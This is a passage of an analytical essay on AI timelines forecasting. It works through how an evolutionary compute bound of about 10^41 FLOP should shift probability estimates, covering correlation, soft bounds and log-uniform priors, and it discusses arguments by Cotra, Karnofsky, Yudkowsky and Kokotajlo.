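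The estimate for neural networks changes too, even though the forecaster treated the two methods as independent. The chance that N is at most 10^30 rises from 20.2% to 22.7%, which matches the starting chance for any method only by coincidence. Learning that some method works with 10^41 FLOP is weak evidence in favor of each candidate, because each might be the one that works. If the forecaster later learns that evolutionary search is the method that needs 10^41 FLOP, the earlier news is no longer evidence about neural networks, and their chance falls back to 20.2%.

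### When the forecaster knows which method sets the bound

Anyone who sees the evolutionary upper bound of 10^41 FLOP knows that it comes from an estimate of how much computation evolution did. If that estimate were perfect, a forecaster would learn from it that evolutionary search takes exactly 10^41 FLOP.

If the two methods' compute requirements are independent, the chance that some method works with 10^30 FLOP now falls from 22.7% to 20.2%. Evolutionary search can no longer succeed with that much compute, so the 2.4 percentage points it had added are gone, leaving only the chance for neural networks, which hasn't changed. The answer would also be 20.2% if evolutionary search needed exactly 10^60 FLOP, since that is also more than 10^30.

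The more precise statement has the opposite effect from a vaguer one that it implies, which may seem odd. The vaguer statement, that the method needing the least compute needs at most 10^41 FLOP, is true in three kinds of case.

| Case | Share of cases | Chance of success at 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search costs more than 10^41, but neural networks cost less | 65.3% | 24.0% |
| Evolutionary search costs between 10^30 and 10^41 | 31.2% | 20.2% |
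| Evolutionary search costs at most 10^30 | 3.4% | 100% |

These average 25.4%. Someone who knows that evolutionary search requires exactly 10^41 knows that the middle row applies, so they have no reason to use the average, which includes cases they know are false.

A forecaster has to condition on all the evidence, so one who has seen how Cotra got her figure but conditions only on "M is at most 10^41" is leaving out which method the figure belongs to. The forecaster may still have good reasons to reach a similar answer, but they have to come from beliefs about how the amounts of compute that different methods need are related, not from the truncation formula alone.

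One such reason is that the evolutionary total is thought to include a lot of waste. If so, the forecaster learns that evolutionary search needs *at most* 10^41 FLOP, and may need much less once programmers improve it. On the illustrative prior, the chance that it works with 10^30 FLOP then rises from 3.0% to 9.9%, and the chance that some method works with that much rises to 28.1%, higher than in any case so far. If the bound on evolutionary search were 10^60 FLOP, the chance that some method works would stay at 22.7%. So where the bound lies matters even if the methods are independent, but only because of what it implies about kinds of evolutionary search that need less compute. The chance that neural networks work with 10^30 FLOP is 20.2% throughout.

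That 9.9% depends on the lower end of the forecaster's prior for evolution, where there is the least evidence. Getting from 10^41 to 10^30 requires cutting compute by eleven orders of magnitude. Someone who considers that practically impossible would give evolutionary search almost no chance at 10^30 both before and after the update, so there would be almost no rise.

### Correlation

So far, the only link between the compute needed for evolutionary search and the compute needed for neural networks has been that one of the methods must need the least. The two amounts might also be related directly. The harder general intelligence is to find by any kind of search, the more compute both methods will tend to need. The usual measure of such a relation is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent quantities.

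For normal distributions the effect has an exact formula. Let m_N and s_N be the mean and standard deviation of the neural-network exponent, and m_E and s_E those of the evolutionary exponent. The textbook chapter *5.3.2 Bivariate Normal Distribution* builds a correlated pair from two independent quantities, Z₁ and Z₂, each with mean zero and standard deviation one:

evolutionary exponent = m_E + s_E Z₁

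neural-network exponent = m_N + s_N (r Z₁ + √(1 − r²) Z₂)

Both exponents contain Z₁, and r controls how much of it goes into the second. If the forecaster learns that evolutionary search costs 10^u, the first line gives Z₁ = (u − m_E)/s_E, while Z₂ remains as uncertain as before. Putting this value into the second line gives a new normal distribution for neural networks, with

new mean = m_N + r (s_N/s_E)(u − m_E)

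new standard deviation = s_N √(1 − r²).

With r = 0.5, the neural-network mean moves by 0.5 × 6/8, or 0.375 orders of magnitude, for each order by which evolution's compute differs from the 10^45 FLOP the forecaster expected. Learning that evolution took 10^41 lowers the mean from 35 to 33.5, and learning that it took 10^60 raises the mean to 40.6. Either way, the standard deviation shrinks from 6 to 5.2. The chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough becomes 25.0% after 10^41 and 2.0% after 10^60. Before any news, the chance is about 21%, a little lower than the 22.7% without correlation, because the two methods now tend to need little compute in the same cases, so 10^30 FLOP is less likely to be enough for one when it isn't enough for the other.

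This calculation treats the compute figure for evolution as an ordinary measurement of something related to N, not as an upper bound, so the figure can move the estimate either way, depending on how it differs from what the forecaster expected. A forecaster who had expected evolution to need 10^38 would raise their estimate for neural networks on learning that it needed 10^41, even though they had also learned that whichever method needs the least compute needs no more than 10^41.

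A correlation of 0.5 would arise if each exponent were the sum of a shared part, which reflects how hard intelligence is to find by any method, and a part specific to the method. The shared part would need a standard deviation of about 4.9 orders of magnitude. Other algorithms, engineered devices and machine learning all provide some evidence on whether real computing methods share that much difficulty. The next table gives, for other values of r, the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough.

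| Correlation | If evolution costs 10^41 | If evolution costs 10^60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.1 | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| 0.25 | 23.2% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.75 | 24.4% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 19.0% | less than 0.1% |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, a finding of 10^60 noticeably lowers the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough. A finding of 10^41 changes that chance little, mainly because 10^41 is only half a standard deviation below what the forecaster expected, while 10^60 is almost two standard deviations above. In the 10^41 column, the chance rises and then falls as the correlation grows. The mean exponent moves down towards 32, which makes 10^30 more likely to be enough, but the distribution also narrows, which eventually makes it less likely. At a correlation of 0.9, the forecaster is fairly sure that neural networks need around 10^32 FLOP, and the chance that 10^35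 is enough has risen from 50% to 85%.

Uncorrelated quantities aren't always independent. The textbook chapter proves that they are when they are jointly normal, as the quantities here are, but it also gives an example where a coin toss decides whether Y equals X or −X. X and Y are then uncorrelated, even though X determines everything about Y except its sign. The amounts of compute that different methods need could be related in some such irregular way. For instance, they might be nearly unrelated over the usual range but all become infinite if no workable design exists. A normal distribution doesn't include infinite values, so whether a workable design exists needs a separate calculation.

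### Where the probability above the bound goes

The table compares the results when the methods' compute requirements are independent with the results when their correlation is 0.5. The method that needs the least compute is equally likely to need more or less than the median in the last column.

| What the forecaster learns | Correlation | Chance that some method works with 10^30 FLOP | Median for the cheapest method |
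|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22.7% | 10^34.3 |
| The cheapest method costs at most 10^41 | 0 | 25.4% | 10^33.5 |
| Evolutionary search costs at most 10^41 | 0 | 28.1% | 10^32.9 |
| Evolutionary search costs exactly 10^41 | 0 | 20.2% | 10^35 |
| Evolutionary search costs exactly 10^60 | 0 | 20.2% | 10^35 |
| Evolutionary search costs exactly 10^41 | 0.5 | 25.0% | 10^33.5 |
| Evolutionary search costs exactly 10^60 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 10^40.6 |

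Much of the disagreement about evolutionary bounds is about the difference between the second and fourth rows. The forecaster initially gave 11.0% to the method that needs the least compute needing more than 10^41. Everyone agrees that a hard bound at 10^41 rules this out, so the 11.0% must be reassigned. Truncation spreads it over all the smaller amounts in proportion to the probability they already had. If the forecaster instead knows that evolutionary search needs exactly 10^41 and treats neural networks as independent, all of it moves to 10^41, because people could use evolutionary search whenever neural networks would need more. The probability of exactly 10^41 is then 15.9%, which is the 11.0% plus 4.9% from cases in which evolutionary search would have needed less than 10^41 and less than neural networks.

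Putting the probability on the bound means that AI should arrive by the time someone can afford 10^41 FLOP, but is no more likely to arrive sooner. Spreading it over lower amounts makes every earlier date somewhat more likely. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the evolution anchor "a particularly conservative soft upper bound", which fits either treatment. Cotra's evolution hypothesis is closer to the first, because its probability is concentrated around 10^41 FLOP and her other anchors cover the lower amounts.

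The effect of replacing 10^43 with 10^60 depends on what the forecaster learns and assumes. If they learn only that the method needing the least compute requires at most the stated amount, the chance of success at 10^30 FLOP is 24.0% with the lower figure and 22.7% with the higher one. If they learn exactly how much compute evolutionary search requires and treat the methods as independent, the chance is 20.2% with both figures. If they instead assume a correlation of 0.5, it is 20.7% with the lower figure and 2.0% with the higher one.

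So if someone already has a reasonably definite estimate for neural networks, truncation changes it little, and nearly all of any change comes from the correlation. But truncation can nearly double the probability of a low requirement for someone with hardly any opinion, such as the forecaster who spreads probability evenly up to whatever bound they are given. Whether it is reasonable to start with so little opinion is a separate question.

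### Soft bounds

None of the evolutionary figures is a hard bound, and conditioning as described so far cannot handle a soft one, because it assigns zero probability to everything above the bound. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that makes a statement more probable without making it certain. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gambler sees a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident that a racecourse will be muddy, and therefore that a horse that runs well in mud will win.

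Under Jeffrey's rule, the forecaster chooses a new probability, c, that the bound holds, then rescales the probabilities below the bound to sum to c and those above it to sum to 1 − c. This multiplies the probabilities below the bound by c/F(u) instead of 1/F(u). Ordinary truncation is the case where c = 1.

The illustrative forecaster gave 89.0% to values of M below 10^41. If a soft bound raises this to 90%, it multiplies the probabilities below 10^41 by only 1.01, and the chance of success at 10^30 FLOP goes from 22.7% to 22.9%. If the bound raises the 89.0% to 95%, the chance becomes 24.2%. The evolutionary evidence justifies leaving about 10% above 10^41, so the bound has almost no effect on this forecaster's estimate. A soft bound is informative only to the extent that it leaves less probability above it than the forecaster already had there. Someone who began with half their probability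 above 10^41 and reduced it to 10% would multiply everything below by 1.8.

Jeffrey's rule also keeps the shape of the distribution above the bound, which may be wrong here. A normal distribution assigns almost no probability to the enormous compute requirements that would follow if evolution was extraordinarily lucky. One can fix this by dividing the range into more than two parts, such as up to 10^41, 10^41 to 10^48, and above 10^48, and choosing a new probability for each.

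A more serious objection concerns the reasons for the softness. The encyclopedia describes Jonathan Weisberg's example of someone who sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. If they then learn that the lighting is deceptive, they should lose some of that confidence. Learning about the lighting before they looked would not have changed their confidence that the bean was red. Jeffrey's rule, applied only to the statement that the bean is red, cannot produce this pattern.

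A forecaster could make the same mistake with nematodes. News that surveys of the worm population are unreliable is irrelevant to how much compute AI needs until someone uses that population to estimate evolution's compute. After that, the news should make the forecaster less confident in the upper bound. A forecaster who has recorded only "90% below 10^41" can't work out how much less confident to be. To do that, they need to keep each source of doubt in the model (the animal count, the compute per neuron, the environment and the luck involved).

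The existence argument is weaker if a forecaster still has some doubt that computers can do what brains do. If they begin with a 10% chance that no amount of compute suffices, and evolution's success lowers this to 2%, the chance of success at 10^30 FLOP rises from 20.4% to 22.2%. It would rise to 22.7% if evolution's success removed the doubt entirely. The remaining 2% does not depend on the size of the evolutionary compute estimate.

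For correlation, softness means that the evolutionary figure is an estimate with an error of its own. Let t be the standard deviation of that error, in orders of magnitude, and let

k = s_E² / (s_E² + t²).

This fraction is one for a perfect estimate and approaches zero for a worthless one. If the error is independent of both costs, the shift in the neural-network mean is multiplied by k, and the new standard deviation is s_N √(1 − k r²). An error of eight orders of magnitude is not unreasonable, since the compute per neuron alone varies by ten. That error equals the forecaster's uncertainty about evolution, so k is one half. With a correlation of 0.5, an estimate of 10^41 lowers the neural-network mean by 0.75 orders, compared with 1.5 for a perfect estimate, and the chance that neural networks succeed with 10^30 FLOP is 22.4% instead of 25.0%. After an estimate of 10^60, the chance is 8.2%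 instead of 2.0%. This is still well below the 20.2% the forecaster began with, so even a very imprecise figure for evolution would matter if the correlation were that strong.

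## The case for letting the bound shift the estimate

People who let the evolutionary bound count usually think that nobody knows enough to have a definite estimate for neural networks. The clearest argument for this view is in the comments under Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, where one commenter defended the bound against the sceptic who had asked about 10^60 operations. If people could achieve something with 10^43 FLOP but not with 10^23, the defender would guess a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough.

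### The rule and its arithmetic

The rule spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between a floor and a ceiling. Twenty orders lie between 10^23 and 10^43, so each gets 5%, and the four just above the floor get 20% in total. A ceiling of 10^60 is thirty-seven orders above the floor, which the defender rounded to forty. Each order would then get 2.5%, and the same four would get 10%. The sceptic had expected the higher ceiling to make no meaningful difference, but the defender replied that a factor of two in probability seems large.

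The defender's other reason doesn't require an even spread. Estimates based on machine learning already cover much of the range up to about 10^40, and it would be easier to believe that they are all too low if the bound were far above them. This argument holds for M, the least compute that any method needs. With a bound at 10^41, M can't be much higher than the highest of these estimates, whereas with a bound at 10^60 it could be about twenty orders of magnitude higher. For N, the compute neural networks need, the argument holds only if the two methods' requirements are related.

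The sceptic asked whether the rule applied to every algorithm. If a known method needs Y times more computation than people have, is there a 50% chance of finding one that needs only √Y times more? The defender accepted this as a first guess for any number known only to lie between two widely separated values, such as how well a single method can do or how much a randomly chosen object weighs. But other evidence will often improve on that guess.

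The sceptic also thought 20% much too high for the next four orders of magnitude, because evolutionary search is nowhere near powerful enough with so little compute. The defender replied that the 20% covers success by any method, and that nobody would rely on this consideration alone. In another discussion of Cotra's report, a critic proposed a bell curve around the amount of compute that evolutionary search should need, with probability added elsewhere only to account for competing methods. The person defending the even spread agreed that a separate curve for each strategy would be better, but pointed out that any list of strategies may be incomplete, which an even spread allows for.

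These replies make the most sense if the rule is a guess about M. The rule can't hold for both M and each method unless the methods' requirements rise and fall together. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of working with 10^33 FLOP, the chance that at least one works is 75%. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether to spread probability evenly over M or over each method's requirement, and the evolutionary ceiling applies only to M.

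### The choice of scale

Statisticians have long used even spreads over orders of magnitude. Harold Jeffreys recommended the unbounded form for positive quantities of unknown size, and it is often called a Jeffreys prior. SciPy's *Log-Uniform Distribution*, a manual page for a programming library, gives the bounded form. With a floor a and a ceiling b,

chance that the requirement is at most x = log(x/a) / log(b/a).

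The main attraction of this scale is that it gives the same probabilities whether compute is counted in single FLOP or in trillions. But ignorance of a number doesn't by itself determine the scale on which to spread probability, and other scales give very different results. The table uses a floor of 10^23 FLOP throughout.

| What the forecaster spreads evenly | Median with a ceiling of 10^43 | Chance that 10^27 is enough, ceiling 10^43 | Chance that 10^27 is enough, ceiling 10^60 |
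|---|---|---|---|
| The number of FLOP | 5 × 10^42 | 10^−16 | 10^−33 |
| The exponent | 10^33 | 20% | 11% |
| The logarithm of the exponent | 10^31.4 | 26% | 17% |

Hardly anyone would argue for the top row, which puts 90% of the probability in the last order of magnitude below the ceiling. The bottom row is a more serious alternative, which the defender preferred for some extreme ranges. If a task is feasible with 2^(2^100) FLOP but not with 2^(2^10), they would guess a median near 2^(2^50). An even spread over the exponent would put the median at about 2^(2^99), almost at the top of the range.

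The range from 10^23 to 10^43 is nowhere near that extreme, and the bottom row's results have the drawback of depending on the unit. Counting in units of 10^20 FLOP turns the two exponents into 3 and 23, and the median falls from 10^31.4 to 10^28.3 FLOP. The exponent is therefore the most natural scale here, though not the only defensible one. A higher ceiling makes low requirements less likely on all three scales, but by different amounts. Lowering the ceiling from 10^60 to 10^43 FLOP multiplies the chance that 10^27 is enough by 1.85 on the exponent scale and by 1.53 on the bottom row's scale.

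### Where the ceiling comes from

*Choosing priors*, a set of university course notes, lists problems with uniform priors that also affect an even spread over exponents. A uniform prior without limits isn't a probability distribution, because its total is infinite. Adding limits makes values just inside the boundary infinitely more likely than values just outside. An even spread over exponents therefore needs a ceiling from somewhere, and its position affects every probability below it.

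Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses how to estimate the resources a problem needs without an upper bound. He says that someone who knows nothing about the problem's scale, except that the resources used so far have failed to solve it, should use a Pareto distribution. The chance that the problem needs more than k times those resources is then k^−α, where α determines how quickly the probability falls. These assumptions don't determine α, so he suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved.

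The chance that one more unit of resources will solve the problem is then α/z. With an even spread up to a ceiling y, it is 1/(z ln(y/z)), so choosing a ceiling is equivalent to choosing α. A ceiling twenty orders of magnitude above the floor corresponds to an α of about 0.02. Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to estimate a plausible range than to estimate α. This is a fair argument for using the evolutionary figure.

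It is also a reason some forecasters could ignore the figure. Suppose a survey of comparable problems gave an α of 0.1. The chance of success within the next four orders of magnitude would be 60%, and there would be only a 1% chance of needing more than twenty, so a ceiling twenty orders up would change almost nothing. The evolutionary ceiling has a large effect only on the estimates of people who have no such survey or don't trust the ones they have.

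Cotton-Barratt also warns that his even spread fails when people already know a slow, repetitive way to reach the goal. The distribution should then have a spike at the amount of compute the slow method needs, because people can fall back on it if they find nothing quicker. Evolutionary search is such a method, and the defender's rule has no spike. The previous section's illustrative forecaster had about 16% of the probability in the spike at 10^41. Taking 16% out of an even spread over twenty orders of magnitude lowers the probability of each from 5% to 4.2%. This correction is modest, but someone who doubts that any quicker method exists should make the spike much larger.

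### A floor that rises

The lower bound also affects the estimate, and it rises as developers train larger systems. If a training run fails, Cotton-Barratt's simple model removes the probability below the amount of compute that run used and scales up the rest.

| Floor | Ceiling | Probability per order | Next four orders | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^43 | 5.0% | 20% | 10^33 |
| 10^23 | 10^60 | 2.7% | 11% | 10^41.5 |
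| 10^27 | 10^41 | 7.1% | 29% | 10^34 |
| 10^27 | 10^43 | 6.3% | 25% | 10^35 |
| 10^27 | 10^60 | 3.0% | 12% | 10^43.5 |

With a floor of 10^27 and a ceiling of 10^41, each order of magnitude gets about 7% of the probability, which is more than with the lower floor. Failure therefore makes success at the next order of magnitude *more* likely. This seems backwards, but it follows from treating the ceiling as certain, since the requirement must then lie somewhere in the remaining range.

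A soft ceiling gives a more sensible result because it treats repeated failure as evidence against the ceiling as well as evidence that success is closer. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10^23 and assigns a 5% probability to each of the eighteen orders of magnitude up to a ceiling of 10^41, and 10% to everything above it. If every amount of compute up to 10^27 fails, the probability of each remaining order of magnitude rises to 6.25%, and the probability above the ceiling rises to 12.5%. If every amount up to 10^35 fails, the probability above the ceiling rises to 25%.

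The floor is also less certain than it looks. A failed training run shows only that one design didn't work with that much compute, and another might have. So 10^23 is a floor only for the methods people knew at the time.

Researchers also usually know more than the fact that past attempts failed. In Cotton-Barratt's example of fusion power, anyone can see that an extra $100 today won't solve the problem. The order of magnitude just above the floor should get less than an even share of the probability if developers can see that their systems are far from the goal, and more if the systems are improving fast.

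### An objection from model size

The sceptic also argued from the size of neural networks, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the sceptic's view, a network with 10^16 parameters is much more likely to reach AGI after one with 10^11 has failed than a network with 10^31 is after one with 10^26 has failed. Networks might improve more and more slowly as they grow, and never reach AGI. It would then be unclear why the evolutionary ceiling should affect them.

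The defender thought the comparison was wrong, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the dispute. But they added that an unknown number is in general much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31, just as it is more likely to lie between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. The defender thus conceded part of the sceptic's point by treating the lower range as more likely, even though both ranges span five orders of magnitude.

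However, the sceptic's claim is about what to expect after a failure, and that depends on whether there is a ceiling on the number of parameters needed. With an even spread up to 10^36 parameters, the chance of success in the next five orders of magnitude is 20% after a failure at 10^11 and 50% after a failure at 10^26. If there is no ceiling, and the chance that the requirement exceeds 10^k falls in proportion to 1/k, the two chances become 31% and 16%, as the sceptic expected. So the example is convincing only to someone who already thinks that neural networks have no ceiling. They may well be right, but the example doesn't count against using the rule for M.

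### Does a distant ceiling make nearby success more likely?

An earlier debate addressed the same inference without relying on evolution alone. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, asks what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, or a trillion times as much. He thought transformative AI very likely in that case, while Cotra's distribution gave it only about 50%. Kokotajlo didn't expect anyone to have that much compute soon, but he inferred from his answer that six extra orders of magnitude were also more likely to be enough.

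In the discussion under *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, one of the reviewers rejected this step, asking why a way to make something for 10^12 dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be made for 10^6. Kokotajlo replied with the example of someone who knows little about construction and thinks a new bridge could need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. They then read that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. Kokotajlo argued that they should spread the probability they had above that figure over all the smaller amounts, rather than concentrate it just below. If the probability is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the chance that the bridge needs less than 10^4 tons rises from 29% to 55%.

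The bridge is an easier case than AI because all the possibilities are bridges, and a shorter bridge generally needs less steel than a longer one of the same kind. Another participant described a case in which redistribution goes wrong. Suppose someone gives one approach a 20% chance of working with at most five extra orders of magnitude, then learns that a different approach will almost certainly work with twelve. If they have learned nothing about the first approach, their 20% should not change. This participant eventually concluded that the right adjustment for low amounts lies somewhere between full redistribution and none, but wasn't sure where.

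Kokotajlo also made an argument that doesn't depend on redistribution. Someone who gives 80% to success within twelve orders of magnitude, but only 20% within six, has put 60% on orders seven to twelve. That averages 10% per order, followed by a steep drop after the twelfth, and he saw no reason to think the eleventh order so much more likely than the thirteenth. He suggested that someone who gives 80% to success within twelve orders should give at least 50% to nine and perhaps 25% to six.

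This works well for his own scenarios, which mostly scale up methods that people already use. He thought they would have been almost as convincing with ten orders of magnitude as with twelve. It works less well for evolution. As Cotton-Barratt points out, a known slow method is a good reason to put a spike of probability at the amount of compute it needs, but the probability falls off steeply on either side of a spike. Errors in the evolutionary estimate would spread the spike over several orders of magnitude around 10^41, but that doesn't make 10^30 much more likely.

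### A ban on large experiments

One participant in the thread under Karnofsky's reply compared the evolutionary figure with a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical set of computers that would use the whole energy output of a star. At the quoted speed of about 10^36 FLOP per second, a Matrioshka brain would need a few months to perform 10^43 operations. If AI will arrive long before such machines, a bound this large may seem useless for practical forecasts.

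Another commenter answered with a thought experiment. In it, all nations agree to ban any AI experiment that uses more than 10 times as much compute as the largest system so far, so everyone expects AI much later. Then someone publishes a convincing proof and demonstration that 100 times as much would be enough for human-level AI. People should now expect AI sooner, even though nobody will ever use that much. If 100 times is enough, 10 times might also be enough, or might become enough after a decade or so of research.

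Under the even-spread rule, a bound can change the estimate a lot even if nobody ever reaches it. If the forecaster first thought the requirement could be anywhere in the next twenty orders of magnitude, the chance of success within the tenfold increase permitted by the ban was 5%. The proof leaves only two orders, so the chance rises to 50%.

The sceptic replied that most of the effect came from the gap being small. Tenfold savings are common within one kind of algorithm, but 10^10-fold savings usually require a different kind. The commenter agreed that the example was extreme but thought the same principle applied to a gap of ten or twenty orders of magnitude.

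The principle may be the same, but one of the two reasons for it no longer applies when the gap is large. Cotra assumed that better algorithms cut the compute requirement by about a factor of ten per decade. At that rate, the proven method itself would fit under the ban in ten years. A method that needs twenty orders of magnitude more compute than the largest system would take 190 years to fit. The argument would then depend almost entirely on spreading probability over methods that nobody has found yet, which is the step that the sceptic disputes.

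The same commenter argued that denying a soft bound at 10^43 also requires giving substantial probability to the view that a large technology company with that much compute, billions of dollars and several years would still fail without the kind of idea that comes along every one to three decades. The commenter found this unreasonable and put at least 90% of the probability below 10^43. This is a good argument for the bound, and it is consistent with the roughly 10% left above 10^41 on the evolutionary evidence, but it does not show how to distribute the 90% below the bound.

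### Bounding the date

Karnofsky's defence of the evolutionary figure depends less on how the probability is divided. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he quotes Cotra's argument that, once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly take "that route or any cheaper route". The figure therefore helps estimate the latest date by which transformative AI is likely to arrive, whichever method produces it first.

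Karnofsky used this to set rough limits on his forecasts in 2021. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The 2060 figure relies mostly on Cotra's projection that extremely large neural-network training runs will be affordable by then. For the 2100 figure, he adds her projection that somebody could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. Both figures also depend on having decades to find better algorithms and collect training data.

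He gives lower probabilities than he would on the argument alone. He would normally translate "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" into 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% for 2060 because he thinks claims about transformative AI carry a burden of proof. He also accepts that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. Developers might be unable to set up training in which a system gets enough attempts at the most important tasks, and affordable compute wouldn't help with that.

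A commenter illustrated the bound's effect on late dates by imagining someone who thinks AI could be one year away or a thousand. If this person learns that in a certain year $1,000 and a few hours will be enough to run as much computation as all of evolution, they should find it much less likely that AI arrives centuries after that year. The sceptic replied that such cheap computation may be harder to achieve than AGI, so the example excludes only dates that hardly anyone takes seriously. But Karnofsky was addressing people who do take late dates seriously, including those who see AI as too distant to think about. He wrote that Cotra's report offers no positive argument for changing the minds of people who expect AI soon for other reasons.

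Karnofsky also thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. When a commenter objected that the two processes are very different, he replied that this doesn't refute the guess that one needs no more compute than the other. If he is right, the evolutionary figure is a soft upper bound on N as well as on M. If the illustrative forecaster were certain that N is at most 10^41, their estimate of the chance that neural networks succeed with 10^30 FLOP would rise from 20.2% to 24.0%, while a bound at 10^60 would leave it at 20.2%. Karnofsky's claim is plausible for human research as a whole, because researchers can change methods when one fails, but it is weaker for gradient descent alone.

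Replacing the evolutionary figure with 10^60 makes an enormous difference to the dates. The Matrioshka brain could do 10^41 FLOP in about a day. Its quoted speed assumes 6 billion FLOP per joule, and at that efficiency 10^41 FLOP would take about four million times the Earth's yearly energy budget, so even Cotra's projection for 2100 depends on very large improvements in hardware and algorithms. At the same speed, 10^60 FLOP would take nearly 30 million billion years. Computers a million times more efficient would still need about twice the present age of the universe. An evolutionary bound that high would put no useful limit on the date, and Karnofsky would have to base his argument on the neural-network estimates alone.

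## The case for treating the methods as independent

People who set the evolutionary figure aside usually accept that evolution produced intelligence and that repeating it would take an enormous amount of computation, but they deny that this amount helps estimate what a different method would need. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes the fullest case for this view. In it, Yudkowsky argues with imaginary versions of Moravec, of the person who calculated 10^43 operations, and of Open Philanthropy. A forecaster could use the evolutionary figure as a central estimate, an upper bound, or evidence about neural networks, and Yudkowsky's arguments are much stronger against some of these uses than others.

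### Different uses of computation

Yudkowsky argues that researchers who design programs and let them learn use computation so differently from evolution that comparing the totals is pointless. Nobody knows in detail how a brain turns computation into thought, and in 2021 nobody knew how the first AGI would do it either, so he argues that we shouldn't assume the amount of computation a brain uses and the amount an AGI needs rise and fall together.

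Yudkowsky describes some of the differences between brains and chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and a rule of thumb in neuroscience is that a brain completes any quick act of perception in no more than 100 successive steps. Brains make up for this by running enormous numbers of neurons in parallel, while a chip can do a billion successive steps per second. A fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but the reverse often fails because many calculations need the previous result before they can continue. It is also easier to simulate noisy arithmetic with precise arithmetic than the reverse. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Karnofsky doesn't rule this out in principle, but he says in his reply that he wouldn't bet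 on AI software being more than 100 times as efficient as the brain in the coming decades.

These differences are reasons to think that biological figures are too high. They don't show that the compute needed by evolutionary search and by neural networks is unrelated, and neither does ignorance. Suppose someone doesn't know how far away a village is and has only a vague idea of how fast a bus or a cyclist travels. Learning that the bus took five hours should raise their estimate of the cyclist's time, because both times depend on the same unknown distance. Similarly, evolution and gradient descent may both need more compute if general intelligence is hard to find.

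Yudkowsky replies that anyone who learned exactly how brains and AI systems use computation would see at once that the comparison was futile, and that a forecaster who can predict this change of mind should make it now. But learning the details could make the comparison useless for two different reasons. The forecaster might learn that the methods have hardly any difficulty in common, in which case they should have ignored the comparison from the start. Or they might learn how much compute AI needs, after which the comparison would add no information. In the same way, a person's height is useful for estimating their weight only until they are weighed.

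So the argument is a good reason to assume a small correlation unless someone can justify a large one, but it doesn't show that the correlation is zero. For the illustrative forecaster, learning that evolution needed 10^41 FLOP lowered the central estimate for neural networks by 1.5 orders of magnitude at a correlation of 0.5, but would lower it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude at a correlation of 0.1. The upper bound on M, the compute needed by the method that needs the least, doesn't depend on the correlation.

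### The 20-watt comparison

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will need about 20 watts, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky argues that if comparing resources were a valid method in general, it would work as well for energy as for computation, so the reasoning behind the argument from biology would also lead to an absurd conclusion about energy. He thinks the energy version looks sillier only because people know how bodies and chips use energy but don't know how brains and future AI systems use computation.

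The energy comparison does fail badly. A computer doing 10^15 FLOP per second at 6 billion FLOP per joule, the efficiency assumed earlier for the Matrioshka brain, would draw about 170,000 watts, more than 8,000 times as much as the human brain.

Karnofsky replied by listing the circumstances in which he would take an analysis based on power seriously. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* there are six:

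- people could measure the power that does useful computing, leaving out plain waste;
- AI systems got systematically better as they used more of this power;
- their power use was just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's;
- they were just beginning to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to spell out as explicit rules;
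- they seemed to reach insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses;
- there was no clearly better measure with the same properties.

He thinks computation is a better measure than power, since the main benefit of more power would be more computation. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware. Even with computation as the measure, he would treat the analysis as only one input to a forecast.

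The list is a good answer because it replaces a bare analogy with things people can check, though some are easier to check than others. For the insect comparison, *Biological Anchors* reports Cotra's judgement that a StarCraft-playing program from DeepMind took about as much compute to run as a honeybee's brain and seemed about equally impressive. The reviewer asks, "Impressive at what?" The conditions also concern the compute needed to run a brain, and nobody has a similar record of simulated evolution producing nematode-like abilities after a nematode's share of evolutionary compute, then insect-like ones after an insect's. Karnofsky's reply therefore supports estimates based on the brain's speed better than it supports the evolutionary total.

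Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the practice of taking a biological quantity as a central estimate merely because biology used that much. It is less effective against an upper bound. The brain shows that a physical object can think on 20 watts, but engineers don't know how to build one, so that figure doesn't limit what their machines will need. Programmers do know how to run mutation and selection on a computer. Whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough depends on the environment, the design space and luck, but it is an estimate for a procedure that people could attempt.

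*Biological Anchors* illustrates the same worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that people will too once they build ships as big as the moon. This is a fair criticism of choosing a measure because it is easy to find. But the moon's size has nothing to do with how anyone would get into space, whereas selection among nervous systems did produce intelligence.

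### How knowledge lowers the requirement

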